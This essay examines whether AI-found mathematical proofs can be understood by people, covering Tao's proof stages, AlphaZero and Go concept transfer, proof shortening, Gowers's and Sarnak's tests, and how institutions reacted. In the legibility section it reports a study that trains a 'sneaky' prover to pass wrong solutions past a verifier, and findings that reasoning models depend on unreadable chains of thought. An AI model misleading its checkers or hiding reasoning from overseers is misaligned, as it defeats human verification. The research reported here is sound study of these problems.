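Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may already use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is that an idealised model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so most of these properties have no description. But most sets of whole numbers have no finite description either, and people still understand arithmetic. The argument also doesn't show that a trained model uses any of the indescribable properties, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

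Formal proofs leave less room for concepts that humans could never grasp, because a Lean proof cannot use a concept without defining it. We can unfold any definition, however strange, step by step until only Lean's basic notions remain, and people designed those. Nobody can give a rat a definition of "prime" to unfold in this way. This does not fully answer McGinn and Chomsky, because someone could follow each step of a definition and still have no idea what it is for.

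In his 2011 book The Beginning of Infinity, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and he thinks something similar applies to minds. Brains are slow and forgetful, but people can make up for this with writing, notation, computers and help from others. The history of mathematics offers some support. In the sixteenth century Girolamo Cardano thought that calculating with square roots of negative numbers was as subtle as it was useless, but students now learn to do it at school.

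The analogy with computers is the weakest part of Deutsch's case. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of Lean's kernel, but she would learn only whether the proof was valid. The fact that people can imitate any computation therefore does not imply that they can understand any proof. The historical evidence is also one-sided, because the concepts people now find easy are the ones that turned out to be learnable, and we could not expect to have a list of any that people could not learn.

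The two views lead to different predictions about the hardest machine-found proofs. If some concepts are closed to us, people should make good progress with many of these proofs and then get stuck at particular definitions, and more time, better notation and better teaching should not help. If Deutsch is right, the difficulty should depend on how much there is to learn, and people with enough time and help should eventually understand any definition. A third possibility is that people could understand each part of some proof but would need 200 years to learn it all. Deutsch could reply that people may live longer or find better explanations, but for anyone alive today the result would be the same as closure.

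A proof that baffled everyone after ten years would be consistent with either view. Deutsch sets no deadline for understanding, and supporters of closure can answer each success by saying that some other concept is out of reach. Better evidence for closure would be a definition that AI systems used to shorten many different proofs, but that well-taught people could not apply to a new problem after years of trying. Nobody seems to have found one, though people have only recently been able to look.

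## Can proofs found by machines be made understandable to people?

Whatever the limits of the human mind, a machine-found proof usually runs into more ordinary obstacles first. Somebody has to take the time to explain it, and other people have to take the time to read the explanation. Terence Tao made these obstacles the subject of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay based on that lecture, splits the solving of a problem into five stages:

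1. Generate a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Communicate it, so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Digest it, which means that others accept the result and work it into their own research.
5. Absorb it into the standard theory, where textbooks present it in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao derives this list by starting with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and asking what would go wrong if people pursued nothing else. They would produce many wrong solutions, so they would need to verify them. They could then have a correct proof that nobody can explain, so they would also need to communicate, and so on. In the past, mathematicians rarely had to state these other goals, because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a technique, then taught it to students who wrote the textbooks.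 Tao thinks that with AI, solving a problem no longer ensures that the other goals are met. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### A backlog at every stage

If AI systems become good at generating proofs and nothing else changes, Tao expects what he calls "proof indigestion", with work piling up at each later stage. Proofs would arrive faster than people could verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone could write readable versions. Journals' volunteer referees would receive more readable versions than they could review, and even the published proofs would be too numerous to work into the standard theory.

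When Tao wrote, Bloom's website of Erdős problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had offered to check. In several cases, the people who submitted a proof said they weren't qualified to judge it. Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three weeks later.

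The shortage is probably easiest to see in the third stage. First Proof used thirty specialists to referee about 40 solutions in its second batch. At that rate, the 719 manuscripts left in OpenAI's October release would need about 540 specialists, and some of those manuscripts are very long. Lean helps with verification, but only if someone has formalised the proof and checked the statement. It doesn't help with the last two stages.

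Tao expects AI systems to get much better at exposition, but he thinks exposition can be over-optimised. When human authors find a step hard, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and readers can use them to tell where to slow down. A polished AI proof may lack them and present the routine steps and the hard ones as equally easy, which would make it pleasant to read but difficult to learn from.

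His main example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he reproduces with the notes he wrote on it when he was younger and very frustrated. He says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. This is the experience of one exceptional reader, and others presumably gave up on the same papers. Friction is useful only if the reader gets through it, and an author could convey the difficulty of a step by writing "this step took us four months".

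An AI system could do something similar. The record of a search shows how many attempts at each lemma failed, which is a rough measure of how hard the lemma was, at least for the machine. Tao complains that AI tools are opaque about how they found their solutions, particularly when a company keeps the workings secret. OpenAI's shortened accounts of the model's attempts for ten of its 372 families may therefore be more useful to a reader than more polishing.

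Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after a formal check. He also proposes a rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. By this rule, Alpöge should not have published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, since he says he had not mastered much of it.

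### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Tao's stages work only if somebody can extract ideas from a machine's work and teach them to people. The best test of this comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

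AlphaZero's neural network represents each position it evaluates as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play the program preferred with the ones it rejected, and looked for a direction in this space of numbers that separated the two. Each such direction is a candidate concept. It has no name and is known only by the positions in which it is strongly present.

They discarded most candidate concepts using two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed example positions to a weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they checked whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted human games.

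The grandmasters first solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each player had only a dozen or so puzzles in each phase, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. No comparison group of grandmasters solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to that type of position. A "correct" answer was AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether the players had learned to agree with the program. The players were also four of the strongest in the world, with decades of training.

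Still, nobody could put the concept into words for them, but they learned it from examples alone and applied it to positions they hadn't seen. Avigad considers that ability a large part of understanding. The same design would suit mathematics quite well. Researchers could give mathematicians worked examples of a definition that a machine introduced in several proofs, then test them on a new problem. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

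### What happened to Go

Go offers weaker evidence from far more people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, and within a few years professionals could train with programs of similar strength. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

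A professional can memorise a program's moves, so playing better moves doesn't prove better understanding. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, found that the gains were concentrated early in the game and were larger for younger players. Memory helps most in the early game, but positions there are also hardest to judge by calculation, so a player with better general ideas would gain there too.

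In Go, a person has clearly learned a machine's idea and used it. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The training exposed a weakness in KataGo, which fails to detect when large groups of stones that form a closed loop are in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the method and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The weakness can be described in one sentence, which is probably a large part of why a person could exploit it.

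Go players could also test what they had learned by playing a game the same evening, whereas a mathematician who thinks she has grasped an idea from a machine-found proof might need months to find out whether she can prove anything with it.

### Training a model to be legible

Another approach is to train the AI system to write proofs that are easier to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) showed that training that rewards only correctness doesn't do this, and tested an alternative on school-level word problems.

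The researchers trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. The prover was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution to make it better at detecting the wrong ones, and repeated the cycle. The helpful prover can do well only if its reasoning is simple enough for the weaker verifier to distinguish from a convincing wrong solution.

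People also judged solutions under time pressure. Training the prover only to be correct nearly doubled the number of mistakes they made in judging its solutions. As the game went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

The prover trained in this way gained only about half as much accuracy as it could have if the researchers had rewarded correctness alone. They called this shortfall a legibility tax. For example, if ordinary training raised a model's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent, the legible model would reach only about 65. A company competing to solve famous problems would therefore be reluctant to use the method.

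*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. The first solves the problem and stays fixed, while the second, called the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. OpenAI does a crude version of this when it passes drafts from its research model to ChatGPT.

A translated proof may tell the reader little about how the model found it. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 models that write working notes before they answer. Most wrote partly unreadable notes and then a readable answer. When he made the models rely on only the readable parts of their notes, their accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so they had been using the unreadable parts. But when he ran the same questions repeatedly, attempts with more readable notes were no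 less accurate, which suggests that unreadable notes are at least partly avoidable.

A more basic problem for mathematics is that Kirchner and colleagues made solutions easier to check, which Lean already does better for anyone with a formal proof. Readers of the Riemann proof want to know why it works. Rewarding a proof for what a reader can do after reading it would come closer to this goal, and Schut and colleagues' teachability filter suggests how. The proof could be given to a weaker model, and its writer rewarded if the model then solves related problems that it couldn't solve before. But a weaker model may learn from things that people can't, and the only way to find out is to test people as well.

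### Is a shorter proof a clearer one?

Several groups have tried to tidy up existing formal proofs. This is attractive because Lean can check that a proof still works after every edit, so a program can try thousands of changes without supervision. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs, using only whether Lean accepted the result and how long it was. The model shortened proofs of competition-style problems from a standard test set by 87 per cent, proofs of Putnam contest problems by 57 per cent, and another AI system's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49 per cent. The Riemann proof was shortened much more than any of these.

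Those reductions show how much of a machine's first proof is waste. They don't show that what remains is clear. The Lean proof for the sum of the odd numbers can be as short as this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The last line splits off the final odd number, replaces the rest by k², and leaves the algebra to a tactic called ring. We could replace it with three lines:

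```
  | succ k ih =>
    have border : (k + 1) ^ 2 = k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) := by ring
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih, border]
```

This version is longer, but its second line contains the key fact that adding a border of 2k + 1 tiles to a square of side k makes a square of side k + 1. A program that favors shorter proofs would delete that line.

*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad et al., 2024) lets the user choose what to optimise. Its measures include length and the share of steps that explicitly state an intermediate result, like the line about the border. The second is closer to what a reader wants, but just as easy to game. The proof of and_swap that needlessly establishes 2 + 2 = 4 states an intermediate result in two of its four steps, so it scores as more readable than the clean version with the same tactics, which states none.

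Both teams measured the text of the proofs but did not test whether readers understood them. Cutting a proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 probably helps people understand it, because they can then find the main steps. Below some unknown length, further cuts probably remove explanation instead of waste. This is presumably why Sernau's team released a readable edition of the Riemann proof as well as a compact one.

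Some proofs become clearer when a reader can run their steps on a computer. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, studied a difficult human-written proof that rare insulating stretches keep certain disordered chains of quantum particles from conducting heat normally. The proof constructs these stretches by repeating one transformation many times, so the two physicists programmed the transformation and watched it act on chains of up to 32 particles.

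The two physicists found that the mechanism worked as the proof requires. For the weakest interactions they tried, the chance of an insulating stretch was at least a million times larger than the minimum the proof guarantees. This shows readers that the mechanism reflects the physics, while the guaranteed minimum is cautious. The physicists suggest that such "human friendly" checks may become important as AI proofs spread, even for proofs that have passed a formal check. The approach only suits proofs that construct something, and small cases can mislead.

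### Gowers's test

Two mathematicians have proposed ways to tell whether AI systems are doing mathematics as people know it. One is Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), written in early August just after OpenAI announced its ten results, he noted that nearly all the best-known AI successes were examples or counterexamples, such as the one for Erdős's unit distance problem.

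One of the ten is about sets of points in which every pair is joined by a coloured line, with no triangle all of one colour. With two colours, the most points possible is five, which we get by colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue. Replacing each point with a copy of this pattern in two new colours gives 25 points with four colours, 125 with six, and so on. This multiplies the number of points by √5, or about 2.24, for each extra colour. OpenAI's model showed that the largest possible number of points grows faster than any fixed multiplier would give. Gowers had tried to prove this long ago.

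He doubts that counterexamples are special, since many theorems can be rephrased as claims that something exists. He guesses that the models know a great many standard methods and can try them very quickly until one works. He says experts are often amazed at first, then look closer and find an approach that a suitable specialist could have found with a small hint.

His test is instead whether AI systems can prove theorems by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural", and that would be hard to find by accident. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he would accept a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

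That problem is about lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists are in line if, in every position, their digits add up to a multiple of 3. How many lists can we choose with no three in line? There are 3ⁿ lists in total, and for decades nobody could show that the answer was much smaller than that when n is large. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found the key idea for a related problem, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to show that the answer is less than 2.756ⁿ. The argument, in a form due to Tao, goes like this:

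1. For three lists x, y and z, multiply together 1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)² for every position i, and count only remainders on division by 3. The product is 1 if every position adds up to a multiple of 3, and 0 otherwise.
2. If the chosen lists contain no three in line, the product is 1 only when x, y and z are the same list. A table of its values then has 1s along its diagonal and 0s everywhere else, and such a table is as complicated as its size allows.
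3. But the product is a polynomial of degree 2n. In each of its terms, x, y or z must therefore appear with degree at most 2n/3.
4. There are relatively few terms of such low degree, which limits how complicated the table can be. It therefore limits how many lists we chose.

Few people expected a solution this short, and specialists now teach it as a standard method. That is what "with hindsight" means here.

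Most of the famous AI results don't come close. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof constructs an example, and Gamburd remarked that nobody had yet put it to Gowers's test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest candidate. It proves a statement about every zero, and Claude's suggestion of a chain of √X lifts surprised Alpöge, an expert. But nobody can say yet whether the proof will come to seem natural, because people have to digest it first. By then they will have rewritten much of it, and it may be hard to tell how much of the naturalness was in the machine's version. This process has gone furthest with one part, the new proof of Deligne's theorem, which Zhang has reworked.

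The Next Web reports two reasons Gowers gave for why models may be slow to acquire this kind of taste. Published papers leave out the dead ends, as Klowden and Tao also note, and he thinks a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning which ideas to skip. He expected his remarks on capabilities to become outdated quickly, and the Riemann proof has already weakened the pattern he started from.

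### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist in Princeton, asks whether machines need theories at all. When his former student Jacob Tsimerman asked him what an AI system would have to do before he took it seriously, Sarnak proposed a test, which Gamburd describes. A prover with no outside data and no theory is given a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan, exactly as Ramanujan stated it, and asked whether it is true. The test is named after AlphaZero because that program started from only the rules of chess.

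Ramanujan's conjecture is a good choice because the statement is so simple. Multiply out

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1,472q⁴ + …

In 1916 Ramanujan conjectured that, for any prime p, the number in front of qᵖ is at most 2 × p^(11/2) in size. For p = 3 the limit is about 842, and the actual number is 252. Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974, using a large body of theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built for counting solutions of equations.

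Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail, both here and on most theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. He expects machines to produce "elementary statistical derivatives" of human theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extended what people already knew about chess. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians will know that statements they care about are true without understanding why, and will have to rethink what mathematics is.

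Nobody has run this test, and the models that produced the 2026 results had learned from most of the mathematics ever published. Gamburd compares the Navier–Stokes run to Stockfish because it built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies even more heavily on existing theory, and much of Claude's code rebuilt established theories that Mathlib lacked. The new proof of Deligne's theorem is more elementary than the old ones, but Alpöge and Claude both had prior knowledge of those. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued in August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That now looks wrong about which theorems the models can prove, but it may still be right about building new theories.

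But mathematicians are now in the situation that Sarnak feared. For now, they know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why, even though the system that proved it drew heavily on human theory. It seems that a prover can exceed our understanding just by combining more of our concepts than any one person has learned. Such a proof is more encouraging for people who want to understand it than one built on unfamiliar concepts, because they already know the concepts or can look them up.

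AlphaZero is also a less alarming model than Sarnak's description implies. Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from it that grandmasters could learn, although, as Sarnak says, the program itself does not explain its guesses in a way a human could understand.

### Should every proof come with a version people can follow?

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) propose an understandability requirement that they call the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is "meta" because it applies to the records that certify theorems rather than to numbers or sets.

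Every reader, whether a person or a program, declares a budget (how much time or computing power she can spend) and a tolerance (how far a simplified version may depart from the full proof). The requirement is that for every proof and every reader there is a version P′ of the proof P that the reader accepts, with

cost(P′) ≤ budget and difference(P, P′) ≤ tolerance

The same must hold after any update to the software. To do this, they suggest storing the proof in a public archive and letting each reader choose how much detail to see. The system would replace everything below that level with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the hidden text. If an update left some reader without an acceptable version, the system would reject the update.

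Their best argument for this is that a single proof can serve several kinds of reader. A specialist might want 200 pages and a student might want five, while a proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Rubinstein's guide, the two long expositions and Holtz's six pages already serve different readers of the Riemann proof, without any axiom.

Yu and Jia's proposal has serious weaknesses, several of which they admit. Nobody knows how to measure the difference in meaning between a proof and a summary of it, and the answer would vary between fields and between people. People with powerful computers could check much more than everyone else. Yu and Jia also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough and faithful enough. Mathematics would then split into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't, which is the outcome Yu and Jia wanted to prevent.

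The requirement is also too strong or too weak, depending on the numbers the readers choose. A reader with one minute and almost no tolerance can't accept any version of a hard proof, so the rule as stated is false. A reader with a very large tolerance can accept the summary "a program checked this", which satisfies the rule even though nobody has understood the proof. Hashes guarantee that the hidden steps are the ones the kernel checked, but they don't explain what those steps were for, which a reader needs to know to understand why the theorem is true.

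Yu and Jia use the 200-terabyte certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem as an example. They suggest that a reader could check a fragment of it and rely on hashes for the rest. But the certificate consists of random-looking constraints, so a fragment of it looks random too. The remark by Heule and colleagues about the four numbers whose colours are forced is far more helpful, and it came from people examining the colourings rather than from cutting up the certificate.

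Yu and Jia are also more pessimistic about shortening machine-found proofs than the evidence now justifies. They thought AI provers might be producing proofs that nobody can compress much, because every small step may be logically necessary. The shortened Riemann proof is evidence against this, though not all of the reduction came from deleting steps.

Tao's rule that the authors must be able to give a good talk is easier to apply than a budget and a tolerance, because experts can sit in the audience and ask questions. Unlike a set of summaries, it also makes particular people responsible for understanding the proof. But it works only for proofs with willing authors, and for most of the 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's release, somebody would first have to volunteer for that role.

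## What is lost if a theorem is certain but nobody understands it?

If nobody explains a machine-found proof, the theorem is still true and anyone can use it. Mathematicians disagree about whether that gives them most of what they wanted or almost none of it.

### Theorems as a by-product

Benjamin Collas, who hopes to bring together the two camps in the dispute over the abc conjecture, thinks a theorem that nobody understands gives mathematicians almost none of what their work is meant to produce. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its "residue". Anyone can copy a theorem, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding behind it through reading, seminars and refereeing.

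Thurston held much the same view, but Collas adds an economic argument. Universities and funders pay for things they can count, such as papers, grants and courses, and nobody pays directly for understanding. This did limited harm while a person had to understand something to prove a theorem. AI companies can now produce the countable work cheaply and leave mathematicians to spend years reading, repairing and teaching the results. Economists call a cost that a business passes on to others like this an externality.

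Collas says AI companies have found that they need explanations too. According to practitioners he doesn't name, models trained on the published literature and on forums did worse than expected, so the companies paid mathematicians to write new material. This evidence is second-hand and only partly supports his case, because it suggests that explanations are valuable for producing more theorems, which he regards as the residue.

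He also claimed in August that no AI system yet chooses which definitions are worth making. He admits that one might learn to, but says somebody would still have to recognise a good choice. He has more trouble explaining why people who only use mathematics should care, since an engineer can rely on a correct formula without knowing its proof.

### What certainty is good for

Someone who doesn't understand a certified theorem can still use it to show that a number is not prime. If n is prime and a is a positive whole number smaller than n, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For example, 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. But 2⁸ = 256 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 9, so 9 is not prime.

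Some numbers that aren't prime pass this test for many values of a. In 1976 Gary Miller proposed a stricter version and showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, we need to try only a limited number of values. Eric Bach later proved that it is enough to go up to

2 × (ln n)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 100 digits, that is at most about 106,000 values. Alpöge's proof removes the "if", and nobody running the test has to know why the hypothesis is true. The practical gain is small here, because three Indian computer scientists found a fast test in 2002 that assumes nothing unproved. But not every conditional result has a substitute like that.

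DeMillo and Lipton are unimpressed by this kind of benefit. They point out that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that a theorem beginning "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" is valid even before the hypothesis is proved. They are right about the logic, but people who need the theorem's conclusion can't rely on it until the hypothesis is proved.

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has defended such results for decades, and lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. His 1993 essay "Theorems for a Price" predicted that mathematicians would publish statements that were almost certainly true, together with an estimate of what a complete proof would cost. For example, a future paper might give Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a probability above 0.99999 and estimate that a complete proof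 would cost ten billion dollars. Zeilberger expected certainty to be expensive, but in 2026 OpenAI's systems produced a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for far less than ten billion dollars. Finding people to understand that proof is harder than producing it was.

Defenders of formal proof also say that human reading was never as reliable as its admirers suggest. Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups had a gap for more than twenty. Michael Harris, a critic of the AI industry, gives some of the best arguments for this side in his Boston Review essay. John Harrison of Intel argued in 2008 that mathematicians should want a mechanical test of correctness because bridges and aircraft depend on mathematics. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University thinks that writing a proof for a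 computer reveals how much a paper proof leaves out, and she uses this method to teach undergraduates. But her argument is about proofs that people write themselves, so it doesn't apply to an archive that an AI system wrote.

A certified result can also save people from a hopeless search. If the unforced Navier–Stokes result holds up, specialists can stop trying to prove that fluids left alone always stay smooth. But they may also stop looking for good ideas. DeMillo and Lipton report Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for other proofs of the same theorem. Their history of the subject gives some reason for hope. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread, in 1896, and still celebrated the more elementary proof that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found about fifty years later.

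### A library of every proof

In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI systems, where visitors could read any book but never write a new one. He thinks mathematicians would be excited and get to work at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he said, because the job is to understand things.

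Mathematics could plausibly remain worth doing even if a library held every correct proof. Mathematicians already have far more theorems than any of them can read, and nobody thinks a student wastes her time by learning a proof that Euclid knew. Somebody would also have to find the proofs worth reading. Adding a useless line to a correct proof gives another correct proof, so the library would hold infinitely many books on every theorem, nearly all of them bad.

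But a company could train its models to do the sorting. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire imagines that any theorem we set out to prove already has a hundred wonderful proofs, because companies have paid mathematicians to teach their models what is interesting or beautiful. He asks whether authors would keep writing if a library of all books existed. If such a library held the best explanations and a catalogue for finding them, mathematicians would use it as students rather than researchers. They could still understand mathematics, which is what Litt cares about, but it would be harder to say why anyone should pay them.

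Litt told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI "is changing how mathematics is done". He expects the end of research mathematics "as it's currently practiced", though not the end of mathematicians, in another Quanta article, which Goforth excerpts in *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI*. The same article compares mathematicians with the staff of an English department, who mostly study literature instead of writing it. Ronen Eldan, who left the Weizmann Institute for OpenAI, recalls a colleague's prediction that mathematicians will be like pianists, who draw audiences even though they play other people's music.

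*Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, observes that no mathematician would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. If AI systems take over the part that people enjoy, some may leave even though there is plenty left to understand, just as some people who enjoy composing would not be happy as pianists.

### How automation could change what mathematicians value

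Litt assumes that visitors to the library would want the same things that mathematicians want now. In a 2022 essay, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh asked whether those values would survive. He imagined a machine called Alephzero that taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight. Gamburd, who draws on the essay, explains that Venkatesh set aside the question of whether the machine would reach mathematics beyond human comprehension, because he was interested in its effect on people.

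Venkatesh's central point is that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". Someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 with only a pencil has a good reason to notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Someone with a calculator can simply add. Mathematicians value many concepts partly because they save this kind of labour, so a machine that does the labour removes one reason for inventing them. Venkatesh thought that mathematicians might rewrite their language so thoroughly that they and their successors could hardly understand each other.

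Mathematicians have changed their standards before. Newton worked out calculus with algebra but would not publish it until he could present it geometrically, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). Avigad wrote in 2022 that grounding mathematical truth in geometry now seems quaint. Most mathematicians would say the subject gained from the change.

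But the people who later judge such a change have usually grown up with the new values. If mathematicians come to care less about explanations, they may not feel that anything is missing. One way to tell is to use Venkatesh's own standard, that communicability is part of the definition of mathematics. The earlier changes met that standard, because people went on explaining their proofs to each other.

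### Public reason and the promissory note

Gamburd thinks the loss would extend beyond mathematics. Enlightenment thinkers wanted knowledge that anyone could check without relying on authority, and geometry was their best evidence that such knowledge was possible. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes reportedly opened Euclid at forty, read Pythagoras's theorem and exclaimed that it was impossible. He then followed the argument back, one proposition at a time, until he had convinced himself.

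Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, the people who accept it cannot comprehend it, and they accept it on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. Medieval articles of faith fit this definition. If mathematicians accept theorems in the same way, he argues, mathematics can no longer show that people are able to reason for themselves.

Mathematicians routinely accept results they haven't checked. Gamburd compares such a result to a promissory note, because the proof exists and anyone with enough training could ask to see it. He thinks a theorem with an unreadable proof is different, because nobody could ever redeem the note.

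His historical claim is that for three centuries the gap between what mathematics certified and what some mathematician understood was zero, apart from a few contested exceptions. The older cases don't fit this well:

- In 1734 Bishop Berkeley complained that mathematicians who used calculus took things on trust and believed what they could not conceive. They had reliable methods, but nobody gave a satisfactory account of why the methods worked until the nineteenth century.
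- In 1970 Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported a theorem about products of three linear expressions that he had proved with a computer. He warned that no exposition could meet the traditional test, that a patient reader should be able to check it, and compared the work to an experiment.
- Haken estimated that checking one of the largest configurations in the four-colour proof by hand would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. A reader could redeem that note only at an absurd price.
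- Gamburd defends the classification of finite simple groups by saying that somebody understands every part and that the community is rewriting it. But between 1981 and 2004 one part had no complete proof for anyone to understand.

Gamburd himself calls the 200-terabyte certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem "a pure certificate", so there was already some gap between certainty and understanding. But people understood the strategy of each of the three computer proofs. Before September 2026, there seems to have been no major theorem whose proof was certified while nobody could explain why its argument went the way it did.

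Gamburd argues less convincingly that authority now lies with Lean's proof checker and the corporation that owns the prover. Owning the prover gives a company no control over the checker's verdict. Collas, who shares many of Gamburd's worries, stresses that anyone can check a proof without the producer's permission or an equally powerful computer. Outsiders judging the classification had to trust a small circle of specialists who had often trained together, whereas anyone with a large enough machine can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. More people can now confirm for themselves that a theorem is true, even though fewer can find out why.

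Gamburd says the turning point comes when a journal publishes a theorem that nobody understands, a prize rewards it or other mathematicians build on it. He proposes that nothing should count as mathematics until a person has understood it and can show someone else why it is true. Since AI companies want recognition from mathematicians, he suggests that mathematicians withhold it and favour whichever company respects the community's rules.

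He finished the essay in September, and the Riemann proof has already tested the idea. Number theorists were citing the result within days of its release, which arguably meets his description of acceptance. Someone whose theorem depends on the hypothesis has little reason to wait for others to understand the proof. The short version also suggests that anyone willing to spend a few years on the proof could understand it.

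### What the institutions have done

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on Tao's blog. Several thousand other people signed it. Gamburd reports that it raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" and that the medallists want humans to keep deciding which problems matter.

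Gamburd records that learned societies responded less uniformly. The American Mathematical Society welcomed OpenAI's announcement the day it was made, calling it "a milestone advance in human knowledge". The European Mathematical Society also called it a milestone, but worried that outsiders could not use the model. The French society complained about the plundering of the literature, the energy cost and the lack of any collective strategy. Forty-two Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society told its president that they considered the situation an emergency.

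Much of this discussion is about credit and access, which are separate from understanding. A company could cite every source correctly and still publish a proof that nobody can follow, or publish a clear proof that uses someone else's ideas without credit. On its page about the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute gives understanding, as well as certainty, as a reason for wanting a proof, but its prize rules do not require understanding.

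The group that OpenAI consulted before its October release can only advise, and OpenAI has met the group's request for openness about methods in only a few cases.

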